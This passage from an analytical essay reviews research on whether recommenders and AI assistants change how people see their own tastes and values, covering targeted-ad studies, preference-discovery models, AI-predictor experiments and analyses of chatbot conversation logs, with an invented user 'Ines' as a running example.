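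Ohio State University's press release *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the four studies. After browsing the web for ten minutes, 188 students saw the same advert for an invented restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected characteristics such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say that the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students in the age and gender group were no more likely to say they would buy the coupon than those given no explanation.

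Since the advert was the same for everyone, the difference came from what students believed about its source. This fits the self-perception theory described earlier. Someone who learns about her own tastes from her behaviour has reason to take notice when a company appears to have drawn a conclusion from that behaviour. A label based on her age and gender gives her less reason to revise her view of herself, because it isn't based on anything she has done. An assistant with a year of Ines's conversations can base its guesses on her behaviour, so they give her more reason to revise her view of herself than a demographic label would.

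The labels worked only when people found them plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves or behaved. Summers and colleagues say the targeting must be at least moderately accurate. This condition gives people some protection against wild errors, but not against a label that fits their record and gives the wrong reason for it, as "values time at home" might for Ines's late forms.

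In another of the studies, people who had seen a targeted advert for an environmentally friendly product felt more environmentally conscious and were later more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The effect therefore went beyond how people described themselves, and it extended to a cause the advert had not promoted. Their values may have changed slightly, or they may have donated to stay consistent with a new self-description, since the donation came soon after the advert. The label may even have reminded some people of a concern they already had, which would have made their self-descriptions more accurate.

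To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to question the same people again some weeks later, without showing them the advert, and offer them another chance to donate. If the shift was only in what people reported, the difference between the groups should fade. The research on predicted ratings has the same gap. In the 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues could point to little research on whether a shifted rating lasts even a day.

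### What people play and what they like

Recommenders also affect what people watch and listen to, as their designers intend. The 2011 paper cites a 2006 newspaper report that roughly two-thirds of the films people rented from Netflix were ones they might never have considered without a recommendation.

A streaming service's records are a poor sample of a person's taste. If Ines has never played any jazz, she may dislike it, or the service may never have offered her any. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the reasons for the gaps are related to what the data are meant to measure. Adomavicius and colleagues consider this problem much better understood than preference pollution, and describe methods that correct for it by giving more weight to ratings of items a user was unlikely to come across. These methods correct only for which items people rate, and cannot restore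 a rating that changed because the user had seen a prediction.

The same gaps make it hard to infer a change in taste from a change in listening. Suppose Ines follows recommendations for a year and plays songs from fewer and fewer genres. She may have stopped enjoying the other genres, or she may enjoy them as much as ever but rarely hear them. If her listening became more varied, she might have come to like more kinds of music, or she might just be letting the service play them.

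An experiment could test whether following recommendations changes what people enjoy or only what they hear. Researchers would turn recommendations off for a random half of a service's users for a year, then ask both groups to rate the same unfamiliar songs from many genres, without showing them predicted or average ratings. The two groups' ratings should differ if following recommendations had changed what people enjoy, and should be much the same if it had changed only what they heard.

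## Whether relying on recommendations stops people learning what they like

Premise 3 is that people who keep relying on a system's guesses become worse at stating their values unaided. For tastes, this could happen if relying on the system limits what economists call preference discovery, or learning what one likes by trying things. If Ines only plays the songs a service picks for her, she may try fewer kinds of music and so have less to go on when a friend asks what she likes.

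Premise 3 requires that people become worse at stating what they like, as when someone could once have said that she likes jazz and no longer can. Nearly all the research on recommendations and learning concerns people who never find out what they like. Someone who has never found out whether she likes jazz doesn't know part of her own taste, but she has not become worse at stating it.

### What people leave untried

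Even without a recommender, people don't fully learn their own tastes. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig had 646 people play an online game in which they bought imaginary food. "Bread" was worth 65 points a unit in every round. Ten invented fruits were worth between 50 and 80 points each, with different values for each player. Players began with only a "starting guess" for each fruit, which differed from its true value by a random error of up to 25 points for some players and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Each round offered a random selection of fruits and a budget of three or six units, and the researchers paid players according to their points.

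Only half of the players who had 20 rounds had tried every fruit by the end, although the average player had come across 98.5% of the fruits. Of those who had 10 rounds, 16% had tried every fruit. Most players with 20 rounds seem to have stopped exploring, since three-quarters of them bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Players were more likely to leave a fruit untried if it appeared rarely, started with a low estimated value or came up alongside more attractive options. Trying something new means giving up something known to be good, so it can be sensible to leave some fruits untried.

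The gaps made players too pessimistic. A player who overestimates a fruit buys it and discovers her mistake, but one who underestimates it doesn't buy it, so she doesn't find out. By round 20, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15 points. A recommender that nudged them towards an underrated fruit would have taught them something they were unlikely to discover alone. Recommenders could therefore help or hinder discovery, depending on what they recommend.

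The players did not lose much by leaving fruits untried. In the twentieth round they earned 95.4% of what they could have earned with full knowledge of their tastes. Some of the shortfall was probably carelessness, because in about a fifth of all choices they bought something they had tried before when they knew something better was available.

This experiment measured what people chose to try, using tastes the researchers had invented. After a participant bought a fruit once, the screen kept showing its exact value, so nobody could misjudge or forget it. Real tastes are harder to learn, since being tired can make a person dislike a song she would otherwise enjoy.

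### A hundred tracks

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters when a recommender narrows someone's experience. Suppose Ines would on average rate five genres of music 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10, but does not know this yet. Her ratings of individual tracks vary around each genre's average with a standard deviation of 2, so after n tracks from a genre, her estimate of its average has a standard error of 2 ÷ √n.

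If she divides 100 tracks evenly, she hears 20 from each genre and has a standard error of 2 ÷ √20, or about 0.45, on each. If a recommender correctly guesses her two favourite genres and plays 50 tracks from each, the standard error on those two falls to about 0.28, but she learns nothing about the other three. The last row of the table shows a compromise of 44 tracks from each favourite and four from each of the others.

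| How Ines spends 100 tracks | Standard error, two favourites | Standard error, other three | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.45 | 0.45 | 540 points |
| Favourites only | 0.28 | No information | 750 points |
| Mostly favourites | 0.30 | 1.00 | 708 points |

If Ines samples evenly, she loses 210 points, or 28% of the enjoyment she could have had. The recommender also leaves her better able to say which of her two favourites she prefers. With the compromise, she gives up only 42 points and gets a rough idea of how much she likes each of the five genres. With a standard error of 1, she can tell a genre she would rate at 3 from one she would rate at 8, but not a 4 from a 5.

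All this assumes that the recommender guessed correctly. If it had predicted that she would rate a genre at 4 when she would have rated it at 9, it would never have played her that genre. She would not have learned that she liked it, and the recommender's prediction would have stayed uncorrected.

### A model of dependence

Rafieian and Zuo build an economic model of this trade-off in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*. A viewer's enjoyment of a film is the sum of the film's features, weighted by her tastes, plus random noise. She can see some features, such as the genre, before she watches, but others, such as a surprise ending, only afterwards. She starts with a rough idea of her tastes and revises it by Bayes' rule after each film.

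A viewer who chooses for herself uses Thompson sampling. She draws one set of weights at random from those she considers plausible, favouring the more likely ones, and watches the film that best fits them. The less she knows about her tastes, the more her draws vary and the more kinds of film she tries.

The recommender may start with less information about her than she has, but it has everyone else's ratings. It uses these to derive a short list of numbers for each film, as in matrix factorisation, and the numbers reflect the surprise ending as well as the genre. As a result, it usually has fewer weights to learn than she does, and it can account for features she cannot see in advance.

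A dependent viewer watches whatever the recommender suggests. She and an independent viewer use the same rule to revise their beliefs about how much each feature of a film matters to them, so any difference in what they learn comes from the films they watch. Once the recommender has inferred what she likes, it may suggest too narrow a range of films for her to learn how much each feature matters.

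Rafieian and Zuo measure the cost of poor choices as regret, the enjoyment a viewer misses by not watching the best film available. Let g be the average gap between that film and the one she would pick from the visible features if she knew her tastes perfectly. An independent viewer's total regret after T choices is at least gT. A dependent viewer's total regret is at most √(2σ²rHT), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, r is the number of weights the recommender has to learn, and H measures its initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. Following the recommender therefore gains her at least

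gT − √(2σ²rHT).

The first term grows in proportion to T and the second only with the square root of T, so if g is above zero, the guaranteed gain eventually becomes positive. Rafieian and Zuo take σ = 0.5 and r = 40 from earlier work on films. With 20 films to choose from and a recommender that starts with no information about the viewer, H is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If g is half a star, the guaranteed gain becomes positive after about 240 choices. This is a worst case, and the viewer may benefit much sooner. In this model, even someone who knows her tastes perfectly has good reason to follow recommendations.

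Rafieian and Zuo followed these theoretical results with simulations using real ratings from MovieLens, a public collection. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and simulated the order in which each might have watched those films, either choosing alone or following a recommender. They set aside 20 of each person's films as a test. The recommender soon chose better among these than a simulated viewer who already knew how much weight she gave to a film's average rating and to 50 descriptive tags.

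They also tested how well a dependent viewer would choose if the recommender were unavailable for one turn. She consistently did worse than a viewer who had always chosen for herself. Rafieian and Zuo write that dependent users "become worse independent decision-makers", but their simulation compares these users with independent ones, not with their own earlier selves. It shows that dependent users learn more slowly, which is a weaker claim than Premise 3. The simulation used real people's ratings, but nobody in the study followed or ignored a recommendation.

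Recommendations helped people with moderately unusual tastes most. People with mainstream tastes gained less because the average rating already served them well, and people with the most unusual tastes gained less because too few other users resembled them. This is mildly reassuring for Premise 1, because the people whose statements a system could least easily replace with other people's data also have less reason to depend on it.

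### What the model assumes

The slower learning depends heavily on the assumption that viewers learn about their tastes only by watching films. Real viewers also learn from trailers and conversations, and perhaps from noticing that a service keeps offering them westerns. The dependent viewer in the model also accepts every recommendation, while real users ignore many. Both assumptions probably make the difference in learning look larger than it is in practice.

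Another assumption, that the recommender has the same objective as the viewer, works in the opposite direction. Rafieian and Zuo argue that a recommender with a different objective, such as keeping her watching, would do more harm. The simulation also treats a person's rating as a measure of her enjoyment, although seeing predicted ratings can change the ratings people give.

### Experiences that come in bundles

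A person can have plenty of experience and still learn little from it about what they like. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who experiences goods in bundles, such as playlists or products with several features, and has to work out how much each part contributed to her enjoyment. She cannot separate the contributions of two parts that always come together. To illustrate this, they used film data to estimate how much each actor adds to a film's takings. They could not separate Daniel Radcliffe's contribution from Rupert Grint's, because the two had appeared in exactly the same films in the data.

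The model also implies a limit on how fast anyone can learn. After t experiences with n goods, the expected squared errors of a consumer's estimates add up to at least σ²n²/t, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. She reaches this minimum by trying each good alone and equally often. For Ines's 100 tracks, the minimum is 4 × 25 ÷ 100 = 1, which even sampling achieved in the illustration.

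A seller can slow a customer's learning about her own tastes even if he knows nothing about them. He slows it most by repeatedly offering the mix of products she has consumed most often, which Della Lena and colleagues compare to recommenders that favour popular items. Offering combinations that break up her usual pattern speeds up her learning. If the seller knows which products she misjudges, he can pair one she overrates with one she underrates by the same amount. The bundle then turns out about as good as she expected, so she has no reason to revise her view of either product.

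A seller would profit from slowing a customer's learning only in some cases. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who doesn't know what customers like. He does best by repeating the familiar mix if he expects them to be disappointed on average, and by varying it if he expects them to be pleasantly surprised.

Jobs also combine several features. If every job Ines has had combined short hours with little responsibility, she cannot tell from her contentment which of the two she valued. Her assistant might conclude that she values time at home and steer her towards more jobs of the same kind. She would then work for years without finding out, whereas she might find out in a few months as a manager with a short working week.

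### Learning from a personalised feed

In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner tested how people learn when software selects what they see. Neither economic model included such a test, but this one was about facts rather than tastes. Participants spent 128 trials learning to tell apart eight categories of items with six features each. The items were invented aliens, according to a conference abstract by Galdo, Sloutsky and Turner. A control group saw every category equally often and looked at all six features each time.

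For other participants, software adapted from a method for recommending online videos tracked which features each person chose to look at, then favoured items on which it predicted that person would look at the most features. These participants saw a narrower range of categories than the control group. Another group chose which features to look at but received no personalised selection of items, and they saw the categories about as evenly as the control group did. The narrowing therefore came from the software rather than from letting people choose what to look at.

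People with a personalised feed formed inaccurate ideas of the categories, according to a passage from the paper quoted by The Debrief. Dolan (2025) reports in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* that they were also overconfident in these ideas.

This experiment is evidence from real people that a personalised feed can impair learning. But the participants were learning about aliens, which had correct categories, and knew nothing about them at the start. The experiment therefore does not show that personalised feeds make people learn less about their own tastes or lose knowledge they already had.

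The overconfidence does cast doubt on one feature of the economic models. The viewer in Rafieian and Zuo's model always knows how uncertain she is. If Ines were like her, after hearing 100 tracks from two genres she would say she had no idea whether she liked the other three. If people are as overconfident about their tastes as Bahg and colleagues' participants were about aliens, she might instead say firmly that she dislikes jazz, and a developer who relied on her answer would have no warning that she had barely heard any.

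### Recommenders designed for learning

Rafieian and Zuo propose making the recommender unavailable at random. When it was off 30% of the time, simulated viewers could choose about as well on their own as viewers who had never used it, and they enjoyed their films about as much as viewers who depended on it fully. Some versions of this policy did better than complete independence on both measures. Rafieian and Zuo therefore consider random unavailability better than strict privacy rules that would ban personalised recommendations.

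In the example of Ines's 100 tracks, she learns the most about a neglected genre from the first few tracks, which may explain why a little exploration helps so much. Her standard error is 2 after one track and 1 after four, but falls to 0.5 only after 16.

A recommender can also choose suggestions that help people learn what they like, which should waste fewer choices than switching off at random. Dzyabura and Hauser (2019), in *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, give the example of a car buyer who discovers on test drives that she had undervalued boot space and overvalued sunroofs. While a buyer is still learning, it may be better to suggest cars she can learn from than the car she is most likely to buy. These may include cars with varied features, cars she undervalues, or cars for which the system's predictions differ from her own.

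In tests on synthetic data, recommenders built on these principles outperformed standard ones, especially when buyers were novices and the system started with good information. Dzyabura and Hauser also found that real consumers changed how much weight they gave to different features as they searched, and that one of the proposed recommenders encouraged this learning. Of the studies discussed here, this is the only one to measure how people learned their own preferences with a recommender's help, and its result is evidence against Premise 3. However, people who learn while searching for a product could learn less over years of having a service choose for them.

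### Someone who already knows her tastes

None of these studies shows a decline in self-knowledge among people who already knew what they liked. The economic models could not have shown a lasting loss, because they don't include forgetting. In Rafieian and Zuo's model, each film a viewer watches makes her beliefs about her tastes more precise, and nothing makes them less precise. They also tested viewers who started with the knowledge gained from 40, 80 or 120 films. The independent viewers still learned more than the dependent ones, but the model gave the dependent ones no way to lose what they started with.

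In Della Lena and colleagues' model, a consumer can become more mistaken about a good. If a bundle is better than she expected, she may give some of the credit to a good in it that she already overrated. But this happens, on average, only to someone who was mistaken to begin with. If all her estimates are correct, each bundle will, on average, be as good as she expects, so she will have no systematic reason to change them.

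Real people forget, and Delaney and colleagues expect that forgetting would make it harder for people to learn their preferences. Tastes also change, whereas both economic models hold them fixed. Suppose Ines loved folk music at 20 and has since followed recommendations that include none. She may still say she loves it without noticing that she no longer would. Her statement would then have become less accurate, partly because she was never recommended any folk music that would have let her check it.

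Even so, Ines would lack recent experience, not the ability to learn from it. She could correct herself by playing a few folk songs, so her case is closer to disuse than to skill loss. If she had lost the skill, she still couldn't say whether she liked the songs after playing them. Researchers could look for skill loss by asking long-term users of recommenders to predict how much they will enjoy unfamiliar songs, playing them the songs, and repeating the test after several weeks without recommendations. If their predictions improved with practice as quickly as other people's, they would have lost little or no skill.

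Correcting such a gap is much harder when trying something takes a lot of time or money. Delaney and colleagues expect people to have more trouble learning their preferences about houses, jobs and life partners than about small purchases. Ines can listen to four folk songs in a quarter of an hour, but trying four careers would take her years. If she follows her assistant's advice and never takes a management job, she may still not know at 60 whether she would have liked it.

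## How people treat AI as an authority on themselves

Whether Ines takes her assistant's advice about jobs probably depends on how well she thinks it knows her. Unlike a film service, which shows users star ratings, a chatbot can tell users what kind of people they are and what they are likely to do. Researchers have tested how readily people believe such claims about themselves, and have searched records of real conversations for signs that users let chatbots make judgments for them. Most of this evidence concerns what people believe, choose or ask rather than what they say they value, so it bears on Premise 2 only indirectly.

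### Invented predictions about investors

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) told 238 people they would receive personal predictions about how they would invest. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with an imaginary $10,000. Each person then read three predictions, one supposedly based on astrology, one on the personality test and one on an AI model's analysis. The researchers had prepared them all in advance. Half the participants read that they invested rationally and could expect above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and could expect below-average returns. The core of the prediction was the same whatever its supposed source.

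Lee and colleagues used women with a bachelor's degree as their baseline. In this group, the flattering AI prediction scored 5.10 out of 7 for validity, meaning how accurate and convincing it seemed. It scored about the same when attributed to the personality test and 0.66 points lower when attributed to astrology. The unflattering prediction scored 1.19 points lower than the flattering one, at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally find invented AI predictions convincing, but this seems true mainly of flattering ones.

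They also found that people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI's, which they see as a sign of superstition about AI. But the three predictions made the same claim in similar words, so people who already considered themselves rational investors had reason to agree with all of them. A separate questionnaire provides better evidence for their view, since people with stronger paranormal beliefs also rated the AI's prediction as more valid.

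Lee and colleagues did not ask participants to describe themselves before and after reading the predictions, so their study cannot show a report shift. It does suggest which claims about herself Ines would accept most easily. She might like hearing that she values time at home and resist hearing that she is afraid of failing as a manager, even if that fear were the real reason she delayed the forms.

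People may also believe a system knows them and be uncomfortable with that. In Yun and colleagues' study, where the model drew its inferences from participants' own chats, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but 17 worried about companies using the technology.

### Two boxes and a predictor

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people act as though an AI could foresee their choices. They ran four experiments with 1,305 people in total, and three used the same task.

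A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only Box B, and she keeps the money inside. Before she chooses, she reads that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She does not know what it predicted, and her choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

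| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, she gets a dollar more by taking both boxes. But if the AI predicts well, most people who take only Box B will find $3 in it, while most people who take both will leave with $1. Robert Nozick discussed this puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem, in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the right choice. Taking only Box B may therefore be reasonable, but it makes little sense unless the AI can predict her choice.

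In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second, the figures were 45.0% with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Another group in the second experiment first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that Naito and Shirado had designed to make people feel understood. The chatbot ended by claiming to know what they would do next. Of this group, 42.0% took only Box B, so the conversation did not strengthen the effect. Ines has exchanged far more than eight messages with her assistant, but this result suggests that an AI can have some authority over people without appearing to know anything about them.

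The reason people gave up the dollar is less clear. Suppose a participant thinks the AI has a probability p of predicting her correctly. She can expect 3p dollars if she takes only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars if she takes both, so taking only Box B looks better when p is above two-thirds. Participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, below that threshold. Those who took only Box B did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did.

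Naito and Shirado think the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted. But some participants seem to have been trying to outwit the AI. One expected it to predict a careful choice, "so I did the opposite". This was a mistake, because the careful choice was to take both boxes, and Box B would have been empty if the AI had predicted that. So some of the effect may come from attempts to outwit the AI or from confusion, rather than from faith in the AI, although all participants had passed a test on the rules.

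The third experiment used invented situations, one of which resembles Ines's. A job seeker has had an interview at one company, and then a second, equally attractive company invites her to interview. The first company makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not go to other interviews. It has already made its decision, so going to the second interview cannot affect whether it makes her an offer. Across three such situations, people chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had. Human experts thus had somewhat more influence than AI. Some participants may have turned down the second interview as a precaution because they doubted that the company's decision was final.

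In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others it always predicted both boxes. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people whose AI always predicted both boxes kept finding Box B empty, and more of them began to take the dollar in Box A as well. They could have learned to do this without trusting the AI. But a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures might have thought the system was learning about its users, which is the kind of mistake Premise 4 describes. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%.

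The researchers, not an AI, decided the "predictions" in these experiments. The experiments measured choices, not stated values. The rules gave participants a reason to care what the AI expected of them, whereas Ines gains nothing by proving her assistant right. Participants also did not know the prediction before choosing, so they could not adopt it as a description of themselves, as Ines may have done with the recruiter.

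### What people ask chatbots

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 45% asked for it at least a few times a week and 12% never did.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people phrase such requests. They say that someone uses a large language model (LLM) as an "oracle" when she asks it to settle a subjective personal question for her. For each of four tasks, they contrast this with a request that leaves the judgment to the user:

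| Task | Oracle request | Request that leaves the judgment to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why do I keep putting things off? | What are common reasons for putting things off? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What might affect whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How do people set fitness goals? |
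| Writing to someone | Write her a message to cancel. | Make my draft warmer. |

Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat (February 2023 to May 2024) and ThoughtTrace (2026). The model labelled 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts as subjective personal questions. Oracle requests made up over 90% of requests in both collections when people wanted to understand or judge something, but only about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

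The 90% figure probably reflects ordinary speech more than deference. People ask their friends "Am I being unreasonable?" without meaning to treat the answer as final, and few would ask a friend to list the perspectives different people might have. Requests about what to do are better evidence about deference because both phrasings are natural there, and people used the two about equally often.

Evidence of a trend comes mainly from people who donated their own chat records. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 between share and date across three-month periods, but this figure does not measure the size of the rise. In WildChat, the shares of requests to interpret and to judge also rose, though only the rise in requests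 to interpret remained significant when they counted all prompts instead of just personal questions.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in individual users from changes in the models and in the mix of users. They also recruited donors who already used chatbots regularly for personal matters, so the records do not show how common oracle requests are among the public. Even a real and widespread rise in these requests would show only that people increasingly ask for verdicts, while Premise 2 also requires that the verdicts change what people say.

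### Users who misjudge their own habits

Before Cheng and colleagues analysed the records, they asked the 52 donors which kinds of request they made most often. Only 12 named the right one. As a group, donors ranked asking for decisions fourth, but it was the most common kind in their records. They ranked asking for considerations without a verdict second, but it was second to last in the records. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

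The donors' reaction to the analysis may be a case of deference. They had given one account of their habits, a language model gave another, and 51 of the 52 accepted the model's account as accurate. The model was good but fallible, since human annotators agreed with its labels in a little over 70% of test cases. However, the donors could check its account to some extent, because the software showed them examples from their own messages.

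If these donors are typical, users would be slow to notice that they were relying more on an assistant, and developers could not learn much about that reliance by asking them. However, someone can misjudge how often she asks an assistant for decisions and still know what she wants.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that showing people their records could help. After seeing theirs, 19 donors said they intended to rely less on the models for verdicts, though nobody checked whether they did. Developers could also change how the models answer. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to figure things out alone, the models gave fewer verdicts. Training openly available models on examples of less directive answers had a similar effect. But when 200 people compared the two kinds of answer, they generally preferred the directive ones, even though they thought the less directive ones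 would better help them develop their own interpretation.

A chatbot's behavior also seems to slightly affect what people ask it. Cheng and colleagues examined data from a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that either flattered them, challenged them or did neither. Oracle requests, which ask the chatbot for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. A less opinionated assistant might therefore receive slightly fewer of these requests.

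### Value judgments handed to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, an assistant distorts a person's value judgments when it leads her to make ones that are not true to her own values. A single conversation rarely reveals those values, so the researchers measured "distortion potential", which is present when a user lets the assistant make moral judgments for her or tell her what she values.

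The scale has four levels. At "none", the assistant helps a user clarify her own values. At "mild", she sometimes asks for its opinion but keeps the final say. At "moderate", she regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person. At "severe", she systematically leaves moral judgment to it. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels.

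Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose researchers led the study, estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations have severe potential for distorted value judgments and about 1 in 70 have mild potential. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which showed moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

These figures suggest that few conversations involve users handing over their moral judgment entirely. They are less relevant to Ines's situation, because the judgments were most often about other people, such as whether a partner was "toxic". A conversation in which an assistant tells a user which job fits her values, after a single question, would probably be rated mild at most. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone asked a similar question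 every week for a year.

The study found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but its method could hardly have detected one. It relied on signs such as a user expressing regret in the same conversation. A user who gradually adopted the assistant's values and came to see them as her own would have no reason to express regret.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, partly because users discussed sensitive subjects more often. But the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also cause such a rise, because users with fewer technical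 failures to complain about would leave a larger share of their ratings on personal conversations.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, which matters if developers train models on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes want to defer. They may also like getting a clear answer. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. This is partly a result of the method, because researchers who identify such cases by looking for regret will find dissatisfied users.

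### Friends, oracles and coins

One objection is that people have long relied on others or on chance to decide what to do. The ancient Greeks travelled to Delphi, medieval rulers consulted astrologers, and people today ask friends or toss coins. If none of this destroyed people's ability to state their values, asking a chatbot may not either.

A verdict can help people even when they don't follow it, as a coin toss can. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected preferences they had stated earlier. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin lands on heads has learned that she was hoping for tails. Ines could learn from her assistant in the same way. If she is disappointed to read that the library job suits her, she has learned something about what she wants, even if the verdict is wrong.

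Cheng and colleagues reply that the old oracles gave ambiguous answers, which people had to interpret for themselves, while chatbots are specific, confident and always available. The point about availability is convincing, but the one about ambiguity is weaker, because people often accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves (the Barnum effect), whereas a specific verdict gives Ines more to disagree with. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Barnum effect helped make their invented predictions believable.

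Cheng and colleagues also asked 520 people to discuss a personal decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were talking to another participant, who was actually a language model playing a human. People made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of their messages to the supposed human. Just over half the people in the "human" group made at least one such request, so asking for a verdict is common with people too, but people seem to do it more with AI. However, the models may have behaved differently when playing a human. The supposed human was also a stranger, and people might ask a close friend for a verdict as readily as they ask an AI.

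### Asking without adopting

People who often ask an AI for verdicts don't necessarily defer to it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines belief offloading as the use of outside resources to form, maintain or revise a belief. On this account, a person must come to hold the AI's claim as her own belief and fit it in with her other beliefs, not just read it. The conversation logs can show what Ines read, but usually not whether she came to believe it in this way.

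An experiment with real money suggests that people can welcome advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people took part, some as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what people did with the money.

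This is a better test of values than guessing which box to take, because participants had to weigh their own interests against other people's. But assistants may still have influence that the study did not detect. People who received advice had stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. Advice could also have made some people more generous and others less so, leaving the groups alike on average. Participants also considered only one donation, whereas Ines's assistant makes a claim about what she values across many decisions.

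Logs also cannot show what people could have said without the assistant. Someone who asks what her fitness goals should be may have no idea, or may have a clear answer and want to compare it with another. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors reported asking AI to make decisions when under stress. When life returned to normal, this person wrote, "I tend to want to figure things out for myself." If that is accurate, the donor had only temporarily stopped using their own judgment.

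### Whether reliance has a tipping point

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a theory of how repeated reliance could become skill loss, which they call "autonomy surrender". Each time a person lets an AI system judge for her, she gets less practice at judging, while the system may learn more about her. A break from the AI can restore her readiness to think for herself that day, but if she goes without practice for weeks or years, her competence declines. Margondai and colleagues predict that she can still perform fairly well without help until this decline reaches a threshold, after which her ability falls sharply and she finds it difficult to stop relying on the AI.

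In the final stage, "preference inversion", a person prefers to let the AI decide, can no longer do the task adequately without it, and denies or discounts the loss. All three conditions have to hold. If Ines could still say what she wants from work but preferred to let her assistant say it, she would just be saving effort. The 19 donors in Cheng and colleagues' study who wanted to rely less on AI do not fit the description either, because they minded relying on it.

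This is only a hypothesis so far. Margondai and colleagues present no new data, and the evidence they cite concerns other skills. For example, after several months of routinely using AI in colonoscopies, doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Finding growths is a specialised task, whereas people express their values in conversations with friends and in choices their assistants never hear about. Ines would probably get more unaided practice than the theory assumes.

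The theory also has to explain why AI would have an effect that earlier technologies did not. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing replaced only memory and calculators only arithmetic, while AI can replace judgment. They also note that companies design AI products to keep people using them, and that calculators do not build up a picture of their users. These differences are real, and the last one clearly applies to assistants with memory. They give some reason to expect a larger effect, but not evidence that one has occurred.

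Margondai and colleagues describe a test that could refute their threshold theory. Researchers would follow people with and without AI assistance over a long period and regularly have both groups work unaided. If ability declined in a straight line as people delegated more, there would be no threshold. But researchers would have to look at each person separately. Suppose ten people each score 80 out of 100 until they cross their own threshold and 40 afterwards, and one person crosses each month. The group's average then falls by 4 points a month, although nobody in it declined gradually. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a smooth decline in the average is compatible with it.

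Researchers could apply the test to values by asking people every few months, with no assistant available, what matters to them in a job, and scoring how specific and consistent the answers are. People would then need to stop using the assistant for a while, since Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Scores that recovered within a few days would suggest that people had only been out of practice.

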